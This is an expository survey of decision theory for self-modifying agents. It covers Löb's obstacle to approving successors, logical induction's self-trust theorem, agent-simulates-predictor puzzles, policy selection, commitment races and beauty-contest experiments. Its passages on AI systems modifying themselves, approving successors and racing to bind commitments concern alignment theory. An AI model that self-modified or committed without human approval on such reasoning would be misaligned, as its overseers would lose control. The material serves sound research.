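The agent can avoid the obstacle by having the successor submit each proof before acting on it. If both use T, an agent that checks a T-proof that an action is safe has itself proved that the action is safe, and doesn't need to believe in general that whatever T proves is true. However, the agent must check proofs as fast as the successor wants to act.

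Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes organising self-modifying programs along these lines. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes each change with a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof before the change takes effect. Amin's example is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level determines how the level below runs. One proposed change would make a number placed in front of other numbers multiply them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts this change because a proof in Lean shows that programs that already worked will still give the same results, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

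The policy that decides which changes to admit can itself change, but only if the level above approves. As in the tower of formal systems, no level has to prove its own soundness. The trusted checker doesn't have to either, but people have to assume that it is sound. Amin lists the proof theory of repeating this process among the open questions.

### Trust without predicting the moves

A self-improving agent deciding whether to approve a smarter successor has to reason about it in abstract terms. If the agent could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor and would hardly need it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this argument in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises it. Fallenstein and Soares call the need for abstract reasoning the Vingean principle,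 after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and call such reasoning Vingean reflection.

*Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would search effectively. They still couldn't be certain of the result. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997.

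The same problem arises within a single agent. As Arbital points out, a chess player who decides to think for another minute must expect the extra thinking to help, without knowing what they will think.

The argument about the successor and the bomb is abstract because the agent tries to prove a statement that begins "for every action the successor takes", and never has to work out which action that will be. According to MIRI, the usual theory of expected utility doesn't reflect the Vingean principle. In that theory, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, so it could work out the successor's choice as easily as its own. Fallenstein and Soares therefore considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

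### Approving copies by proving less

One way around the obstacle is to weaken the agent's safety requirement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe Benja Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, which lets an agent approve a successor with exactly the same axioms. A simplified version adds to PA a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number and, for every formula φ, an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the extended system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1) is true. The agent takes an action only if the extended system proves that nothing bad will happen for κ steps.

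Now the agent considers handing over to a copy of itself on the next step. The copy will act only if it has a proof that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the new axiom lets the agent conclude that nothing bad will happen for κ−1 steps after the handover. The agent can check the handover step directly, which gives it the κ steps it needs. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve the copy, and the copy can later approve another.

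The new axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. When κ is 0 they are trivially true, so everything the system proves is true. If everything it proves is true when κ is 5, then the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when κ is 6. The same argument works for every other number. Someone outside the system can conclude that nothing bad will ever happen. The agent can't, because it can prove safety only for κ steps and doesn't know what κ is. The method also doesn't extend to a goal such as eventually finishing a task, because no finite number of steps without success violates that goal.

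In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) weakens the requirement differently. A program may be asked whether it wants some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that begins with it. The obvious rule is to accept a successor only with a proof that the successor meets this standard. A program with this rule can't prove that it meets the standard itself, for the same reason as in the bomb example.

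Payor instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the provably good successors is then good by definition. This is trivial to prove, so the program accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts every successor that the original rule would accept.

However, to conclude that the chain will keep taking chocolate, one must assume that the proofs are sound, which the program can't prove. Payor's program has a proof that its successors will have proofs, and treats that as enough. It also rejects some programs that it should accept, such as one that approves a successor on finding a proof that a proof of goodness exists. Payor considers the method brittle and notes that someone else had proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier.

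### Logics that drop one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem depends on a few conditions, so it may not apply to a reasoner that fails one of them. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief, where □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ rather than that φ is provable. The standard logics include positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. This corresponds to □A → □□A, the third fact used in the proof of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, the most widely used logics lead to contradictions.

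Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. The agent believes φ only if, roughly, it has some reason to think that it knows φ. Löb's theorem no longer follows, and the agent can believe that its beliefs are consistent. The drawback is that it may believe something without believing that it does.

These logics still face a paradox about knowledge. They keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know D, which is D itself. By the rule, the agent then knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument is a version of a paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's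 proof that the logics are sound uses models that do not provide for sentences like D, although the paper argues that a realistic agent must be able to consider them.

Because the belief half of the logics has no truth axiom, this argument doesn't affect it, but the agent also gets no general assurance that its beliefs are true or that an identical successor's will be. An agent that acts on ordinary PA proofs can't use this escape, because PA proves □A → □□A and the agent's designer can't drop it.

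### Logical induction

Using probabilities is another way around the problem, because Löb's theorem is about proof and doesn't carry over directly to degrees of confidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) gives a theory for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Prices change each day, while a separate process keeps adding theorems of a formal system such as PA to a list.

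A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling tickets. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far leave open. A logical inductor is a procedure that sets prices so that no trader can exploit the market. For example, if no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of a ticket on a very distant digit being 7 should be about 10 cents until the digit has been computed. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that is a logical inductor, but it is far too slow to use.

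A logical inductor that is given the theorems of PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. Its probability for PA's consistency converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases.

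An agent deciding whether to hand over to its future self needs to know how its present and future beliefs should relate. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, an agent's present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert, and notes many apparent counterexamples. For example, a person about to drink heavily may expect to feel sure later that they can drive home safely, but has no reason to feel sure of it now.

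Logical inductors satisfy this principle in the limit, but an agent can satisfy it without trusting its future self. Suppose an agent expects its future probability for a claim to be either 90 or 10 per cent, with equal chances. It also thinks the claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true if that future probability is 90 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent. Its present probability is 50 per cent, which equals the average of the two possible future ones, yet it expects its future self to be badly wrong either way.

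An agent that really trusted its future self would give a statement a probability of at least p when supposing that its future probability for the statement is at least p. This can't hold exactly for every statement. Let L be the statement "on day 1,000, the agent's probability for L will be below 50 per cent". If that probability is 50 per cent or more, L is false. So an agent that supposes its probability for L on day 1,000 will be at least 50 per cent should give L a probability of 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account from 2017, explains that exact trust is therefore not even desirable.

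The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one. It gives no weight to cases where the future probability is p or less, full weight to cases where it is above p + δ, and partial weight to those in between. The present probability of the statement, averaged with these weights, is at least p in the limit. This holds for any margin δ the agent can compute efficiently, including one that shrinks over time. Statements like L cause no contradiction because their future probability can stay so close to the cutoff that the agent can't tell in advance which side it will fall on.

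The future self may be far stronger than the present one. On day n, the theorem can apply to the inductor's beliefs on day 2^n, when it will have processed many more proofs and done much more computing. This comes closer to Vingean reflection than the descending tower does, because the agent trusts a stronger reasoner without knowing its conclusions.

But the theorem doesn't establish on which day this trust becomes reliable, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also applies only to later stages of the same procedure, given the same list of theorems, so it offers a supervisor no guarantee about a different reasoner, however able.

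### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

An agent can be right about its future beliefs without being content with its future choices. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other given the chance. Their agents follow a version of updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in.

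If such an agent chooses its whole plan for every situation in advance, it has no reason to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on what it does and not on how it reasons. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying, because a single decision settles everything and no later choice requires trust. Their main theorem concerns agents that make each choice separately. Suppose the agent could modify itself now in a way that forces one of its later choices:

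1. Making the modification is worth the same as merely appearing to make it while being sure to make that later choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later choice.
3. The agent expects its later self to choose at least as well as in that combination, even though it doesn't know what the choice will be.
4. So some action that leaves its later self free is worth at least as much as the modification.

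Steps 1 and 3 rest on assumptions, one of which excludes situations where an agent fails to coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, then forgets the choice and chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too, and would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

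The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single later choice. Its most demanding assumption, in step 3, is that even if the agent doesn't know its later choice, its estimate of how good that choice will be is at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

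*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of notes that builds on this proof, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, modifying itself can seem at most ε better than leaving itself alone. Even a small error can be enough to make the agent modify itself.

Demski and colleagues hope to combine their approach with logical induction, which handles limited computing power but doesn't yet support a suitable version of their decision theory. They also want theorems about when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and say the current theorems are far from being a source of practical advice. In their main theorem, a single set of beliefs and values governs both the earlier and the later choice. A person deciding whether to trust an AI system would first have to establish that its values were acceptable.

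## Thought experiments in which the better predictor does worse

An agent that can work out the prediction in Newcomb's problem before choosing may end up with less money than an agent that can't. The AI researcher Gary Drescher described such a case, which became known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor knows only the agent's decision theory and computing power, and does not simulate the agent. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program and read off the forecast.

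The agent has already computed the forecast when it compares its options, so it treats the forecast as fixed. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because it knows that the agent will compute the forecast and then reason this way. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that was too weak to compute the forecast, and that the predictor expected to take only the closed box, would have got $1,000,000. The stronger agent's loss doesn't involve diagonalization, because the agent isn't trying to make the forecast wrong and the forecast is right.

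Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory. The early formal versions of this theory set aside only what the agent observes, not what it can deduce. This agent can deduce the forecast, so those versions don't recommend taking one box, even though an agent that could commit itself in advance would commit to that choice. One reader suggested that the agent should choose not to simulate the predictor. The reply was that the formal theories included no concept of when to stop thinking, and that the challenge was to find a general theory that solves the problem without a special rule for it.

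### Stronger axioms against more computing power

Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the FairBot paper, compared two formal versions of the problem. In each, one party searches PA proofs of any length and the other searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols. The first party has more computing power, while the second has stronger axioms, which can prove that PA is sound. The two versions differ only in which party is the agent.

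The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents this kind of search as a simple formal version of updateless decision theory. The predictor fills the closed box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. Otherwise, including when it finds no proof either way, it leaves the box empty.

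Both cases rely on a lemma about programs that give one of two answers and that ZFC can quickly prove will stop. For such a program, ZFC has a short proof that the program giving a certain answer is equivalent to PA proving that it does. If PA proves that the program gives an answer, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program gives an answer, PA can prove this by writing out the program's whole run. ZFC needs only roughly log N symbols to show that this PA proof exists, because it doesn't have to write out the run itself.

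In the first case, the agent searches ZFC and the predictor searches PA.

1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC briefly proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the closed box. Taking one box therefore brings $1,000,000, and taking both brings $1,000.
2. If ZFC is consistent, the agent always receives the amount named in the proof it acts on, because ZFC can also prove what the agent did and what it received. So the agent finds no proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, and none that taking both boxes leads to $1,000,000.
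3. By step 1, it does find a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, as long as N is large enough for the proof to fit. It takes one box.
4. PA proves this by writing out the agent's run, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

In the second case, the agent searches PA and the predictor searches ZFC.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the predictor. Whether the closed box is full or empty, PA can prove it by writing out the predictor's run.
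2. PA is sound, so the agent always receives the amount named in the proof it acts on.
3. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent acts on a proof that names this amount, and only taking both boxes brings it.
4. Suppose the box is empty. The agent can then receive at most $1,000, and PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. Again, only taking both boxes brings the amount named.
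5. So the agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC can prove this in few symbols, because it knows that PA is sound and doesn't need to know which case holds. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to N symbols | PA, any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, up to N symbols | Both boxes | $1,000 |

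The predictor is right in both cases. The first agent can't follow the predictor's much longer search, so it can learn about the closed box only through its own choice. The second agent can work out what the box holds without considering its own choice, and therefore misses out on the million.

### Proof length and trust in the predictor

LaVictoire estimated that the number of symbols PA needs to write out a program's run is proportional to the program's running time. A commenter pointed out that the obvious proof is longer. After t steps, the tape of a Turing machine can hold about t symbols, so writing out the tape at every stage of an N-step run takes on the order of N² symbols. The commenter expected the length of the full proof to be polynomial in N.

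This doesn't affect the two results, because the PA searcher has no limit on proof length, but it would matter if both parties had finite budgets. In the first case, an agent that tries every string of up to N symbols, from an alphabet of 50, may run for more than 50^N steps. A predictor that proves the agent's choice by writing out this run needs a budget exponentially larger than the agent's.

A commenter in the same discussion questioned whether the second agent makes a mistake. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't be sure that the predictor's proofs are reliable, and it is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found the result worrying, because PA proves that taking one box leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000, so the agent seems to be making a real comparison of its options when it isn't.

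The agent would do no better if it trusted the predictor. Suppose its axioms included the claim that whatever the predictor proves about the agent's choice is true. If the predictor proved that the agent takes both boxes, the agent could prove it too. The agent could then also prove "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000", because an implication with a false "if" part is true. It would act on this and take one box, so the predictor would have proved something false. Similarly, a proof that the agent takes one box would lead it to take both. If ZFC is sound, the predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

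*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, shows that the result also holds when both searches are infinite, not just one. The predictor searches all ZFC proofs, using an oracle for the halting problem. The agent has a more powerful oracle and searches proofs from PA plus every true statement that all numbers have some property a computer can check. The predictor's move depends on whether certain proofs exist. If a proof exists, PA can verify it, and if none exists, that fact is one of the added axioms. ZFC also proves that all of these axioms are true, so the lemma still holds and the outcomes are the same. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The model is cleaner than LaVictoire's, but it gives the agent no way to avoid this result.

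### A game of naming numbers

Better prediction can also hurt a player whose opponent makes only a general guess. In a game that Vladimir Slepnev devised in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both receive nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a human who plays against an agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know how the agent works in detail, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee it, and its best reply will be 1. The human therefore writes 9 and the agent writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.)

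Every pair of numbers that sums to 10 is a Nash equilibrium, so the rules favour neither player. The agent's ability to predict leads to such an unequal equilibrium. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent gives the human something like an "epistemic high ground". The human relies only on the agent's reputation, so the agent can't change the human's number by adopting a tougher policy that the human will never examine.

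*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game so that the numbers go up to 3 and must sum to at most 3. If the players consider only 1 and 2, the payoffs in dollars are these:

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Write 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Write 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Readers of the post pointed out that this is not really a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a greedy opponent is to give way. It is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The match is not exact, because a player who writes 1 gets $1 whatever the other does, whereas a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too.

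One reader recalled a saying that if you play Chicken with God, God loses, because God knows you have resolved not to swerve and so has to swerve. Another observed that a car with a rock on its accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. A third objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything. But the example works equally well with a human driver who panics or reacts too slowly, and who does have preferences.

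The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it correctly forecasts the weaker player's number with probability p, and writes 2 whenever it wrongly expects a 1. If the weaker player writes 2, they get $2 with probability p and otherwise nothing, an average of 2p dollars. Writing 1 guarantees $1, so writing 2 is better on average whenever p is above 50 per cent. In the original game, if the predictor writes 5 when it fails to foresee a 9, then writing 9 averages 9p dollars, which is more than the guaranteed $5 from writing 5 once p is above about 56 per cent.

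Several readers replied that this was just commitment. As the economist Thomas Schelling stressed, a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up options. A player who writes 9, shows it to the other player and leaves the room gets the same $9 without any predictor. But others noted that the human in Slepnev's game makes no binding promise and sends no message.

The sceptics are largely right about the mechanism, since a forecast makes a private decision as visible as a public one. But ordinary commitment takes some effort, and it fails if the other side never hears of it. A human whose opponent always simulates them doesn't have to make that effort or announce the decision. The comparison with commitment also helps identify the agent's weakness, which is that it always gives the best reply to its forecast. An agent that wrote 5 whatever it foresaw would get $5 against a human who knew this and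 adjusted. Against a human who wrote 9 regardless, it would get nothing, when giving way would have earned it $1.

### Deciding while the predictor can still follow

The most direct fix is for the agent to decide before it computes the forecast. The limited predictor problem is a version of Newcomb's problem designed to test this. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes the agent will take both boxes if the program hasn't finished by then. An agent that tracks its own running time can look for a proof that stopping early and taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and act as soon as it finds one.

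This works if N is very large and has a short definition, such as a few stacked exponents, but fails if N has no description shorter than its digits. Any proof about the game must include the predictor's program, which contains N. If N is about a billion, writing it takes 30 bits, and there are about a billion 30-bit strings. An agent that searches by brute force therefore can't expect to reach the proof before the predictor stops watching.

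Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that also settles its choice early enough for a weaker predictor to simulate it, and that uses probabilities for mathematical claims it can't yet prove. Mennen intended it as the simplest solution that takes one box for good reasons, but acknowledged a problem when the predictor has both stronger axioms and more computing power. The agent might treat its own choice of both boxes as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent and that the predictor is therefore unreliable. Mennen had no proof that the algorithm avoids this. It seemed to behave reasonably only if the agent did not trust itself too much, and limiting its self-trust would be a serious handicap in a series of decisions.

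The algorithm also needs changes if the agent has to both choose a box and report the result of a full simulation of the predictor. The agent would have to split its output into parts early on and choose each part separately. Mennen had no good answer to a variant in which the simulation's result serves as a key.

### Choosing a policy after little thought

An agent can choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, instead of choosing a single action early. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer releases it only after predicting that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the blackmailer releases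 the virus. An agent that chooses its policy in advance will refuse to pay, so it never receives the demand.

But an agent with enough computing power may already have worked out the other party's prediction when it chooses its policy, so it has to choose before doing certain calculations as well as before seeing certain evidence. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way to do this with logical induction. The agent has a logical inductor's beliefs from day n, but it chooses its policy using only the beliefs from a much earlier day, f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n and n is a million, the agent chooses its policy on day 20. The policy is a program that takes the beliefs from day n and returns an action, so the later reasoning can affect the action only in the way the policy allows.

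In Demski's version of agent simulates predictor, the predictor has the beliefs of some day g(n) before day n, so the agent can compute exactly what the predictor will do. If the agent chooses its policy on a day f(n) that comes long enough before g(n), the predictor can also work out which policy the agent chose. On day f(n), the agent doesn't yet know the forecast but can believe that it will depend on the policy. The best policy is then to predictably take one box.

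How predictably the agent should take one box depends on the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the agent's best policy is to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time, which averages nearly $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to that probability, the best policy is to take one box every time.

The method handles several related problems. In counterfactual mugging, an agent loses a coin toss and a predictor asks it for money. Had the toss gone the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the money after losing. A mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of π, can take the place of the coin. The agent pays if it can't yet compute that fact on day f(n), because paying still has the higher expected value on that day.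 In another example, a creator runs an agent only after checking that its code will make it plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It chooses to plant them if it doesn't yet know on day f(n) whether it exists.

A puzzle called Troll Bridge appears to defeat the method. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. But it sometimes picks a policy at random in order to learn, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason, which leaves it with 0. Löb's theorem then seems to stop the agent from ever deliberately crossing:

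1. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing leads to 0. It then never crosses by choice.
2. So if it crosses, it is crossing at random, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, crossing does lead to 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and once the agent finds it, it stays where it is.

Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, since f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to be ruined as soon as the theorem prover began to prove that crossing was bad.

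The larger difficulty is choosing f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, the logical inductor's beliefs are still close to arbitrary, and the policy may be foolish. If it chooses too late, it already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. The theory provides no way to pick the right time, which is why Demski calls the method "a dirty trick".

Richard Ngo suggested that the agent use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the stage in which it chooses its policy. Martín Soto replied that this adds layers without removing the trade-off, because the agent can still make silly choices at the first stage. Soto thinks no general solution exists, and one has to ask which choices of f work well in the situations that agents actually meet.

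Policy selection also doesn't obviously help in Slepnev's number game. The human writes 9 without finding out the agent's policy, so the agent's best policy is still to write 1. Demski expected games between two policy-selecting agents to turn out very differently if the agents had different functions f, but did not work out how.

### Learning which strategies pay

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a theory for agents that face a problem repeatedly. The agent has a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. In every round, the agent sets aside the models that don't match the payoffs it gets. From the rest, it picks the model whose best strategy has the highest predicted payoff, and follows that strategy.

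This agent learns to take one box in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. Its list of models includes the true one, in which the strategy "always take one box" earns $1,000,000 because the predictor can easily foresee such a simple strategy.

A simpler learner, which compares single actions, does badly. To find out what each action is worth, it occasionally picks one at random. The predictor is too weak to foresee these random picks, so the amount in the closed box doesn't depend on them, and taking both boxes always seems to bring $1,000 more. The learner takes both boxes more and more often until it gets only $1,000 a round.

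Asymptotic decision theory has different gaps from policy selection. It does not pay in counterfactual mugging, and it optimises each choice separately rather than a series of choices. Because it is optimistic, it also needs a finite list of models. Suppose the list were infinite and, for each number n, included a model in which a button gives n electric shocks and then gives rewards forever. However many shocks the agent had received, there would still be a model in which the next press gives a reward, so the agent would keep pressing.

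Researchers had set the theory aside because they thought two agents using it would crash in Chicken. According to the write-up, that argument mixed up two versions of the opponent, one that considers a single model and one that considers three. In the corrected version, an agent that kept driving straight would keep crashing, so the model that predicted otherwise would stop matching the agent's payoffs, and the agent would learn to swerve. It remained an open conjecture that the theory does as well as the best strategy in every model that continues to match the agent's payoffs, even with restrictions on the models. The write-up's author suspected it was false.

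### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well if the problem punishes agents for using it. A predictor might, for example, pay only agents that always choose the first option in alphabetical order, but this would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. Defenders of Newcomb's problem say that it is fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* accepts this defence for the standard problem but doubts that it works for Agent Simulates Predictor. There, the predictor can foresee the agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so two agents that both take one box may receive different amounts if the predictor can follow the reasoning of only one.

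One response is to imagine a long series of rounds in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. If an agent consistently takes one box, the predictor comes to expect it, whatever the agent's code. The agent's long-run payoff then depends on its policy, not its algorithm.

When the problem is repeated, an agent that cares about later rounds has an ordinary reason to take one box now, since this teaches the predictor to fill the box next time. Both sides of one online debate about the repeated version agreed that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor's first guess is fixed and the agent cares very little about the future.

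Two sides disagreed about a predictor that has time to study the agent before the first round. One side held that the agent could decide early in its deliberation, where even a slow predictor would see the decision, and that failing to do so was a mistake. The other side asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time, unless the agent had learned this from earlier encounters.

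The usual test of a game's fairness, that agents who make the same choice get the same payoff, is also too weak. The write-up on asymptotic decision theory describes a game in which the agent may take only one of two boxes. The predictor works out which box a certain decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. Everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount, so the game passes the test. But agents that follow the targeted theory never get the $1,000, which an agent following a different theory can get by taking the other box.

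The complaint that agent simulates predictor is unfair seems correct for a single round, since the payoff depends on more than the agent's choice of boxes. But an agent can often choose how long to think before it decides, as in the limited predictor problem. If we count how long it thinks as part of its choice, the problem is no more unfair than a test with a time limit.

### Commitment races

An agent that gains by deciding early has a reason to decide even earlier if its opponent might do the same. One reader asked why the predictor in Slepnev's game doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. If the human has also settled on 9, both get nothing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers this danger for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents don't care, for example, whether their present options result from someone else's past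 malice, so an opponent can gain by committing first and leaving them to choose the best remaining option.

Kokotajlo argues that these agents may want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. An agent that commits early knows little and may commit to something foolish, but if it waits, it may find that others have already bound themselves. The race to commit is a collective action problem because each agent gains by committing earlier than would be best for the group. Kokotajlo describes these claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and suggests that developers who build highly general AI and let it modify itself may set off such a race.

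Thinking is risky in a race of this kind, because an agent that works out that its opponent will never give way then has a reason to give way itself. It loses because of what it has learned, like the agent that computes the forecast in Newcomb's problem.

An agent could protect itself by refusing to simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, at first relied on this defence to argue that superintelligent systems would avoid the problem. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that resisting an opponent's influence is easy. The author still thought the proposal might limit the damage if both sides raced and their commitments overlapped slightly. In Slepnev's game, for example, two players who each commit to $6 overlap by only $2, but they lose everything.

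Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and may make that decision depend on what the others have decided. The delay can set off new races over these conditional decisions, and it helps only if the parties adopt the procedure before they start making binding commitments.

A more ambitious suggestion is for each agent to give its opponent the highest payoff when the opponent does its part in a fair outcome and this is easy to verify. But each agent first has to consider what the other will do, and agents in a race have reason to avoid that. They will consider it only if they think it unlikely to weaken their bargaining position, or if the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk.

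Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to avoid commitment races. Kokotajlo is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. An AI system clever enough to find one might make its commitments before it does, or might inherit bad ones from the people who built it.

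## Experiments on people and language models that reason to different depths

People usually have to guess how far an opponent will think, because they can't read its source code or search for proofs about it. Thinking further than the opponent helps only if that guess is about right. Since the 1990s, economists have studied this with a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Researchers now give the same game to language models.

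The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. The average can't exceed 100, so two-thirds of it can't exceed 67, and nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. If everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to go above two-thirds of 67, which is about 44, and the same reasoning continues down to 0. This argument works only if each player expects all the others to follow it to the end. Economists call the game a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

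### The guess at each level

In level-k reasoning, players take only a few steps, starting from 50. A level-0 player ignores the others and chooses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players by guessing two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and therefore guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player assumes that all opponents are at level k−1 and guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. (A player's own guess also affects the average, so the exact best reply is slightly lower, but people in experiments don't seem to calculate this.)

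Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, give players more accurate beliefs. A player who takes k steps expects opponents at every lower step, in the right proportions, but still assumes that nobody takes k or more steps. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, there are three step-1 players for every two step-0 players. A step-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

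| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

As players take more steps of reasoning, level-k guesses fall towards 0, but cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who take many steps have nearly correct beliefs about everyone else, so another step hardly changes their guess.

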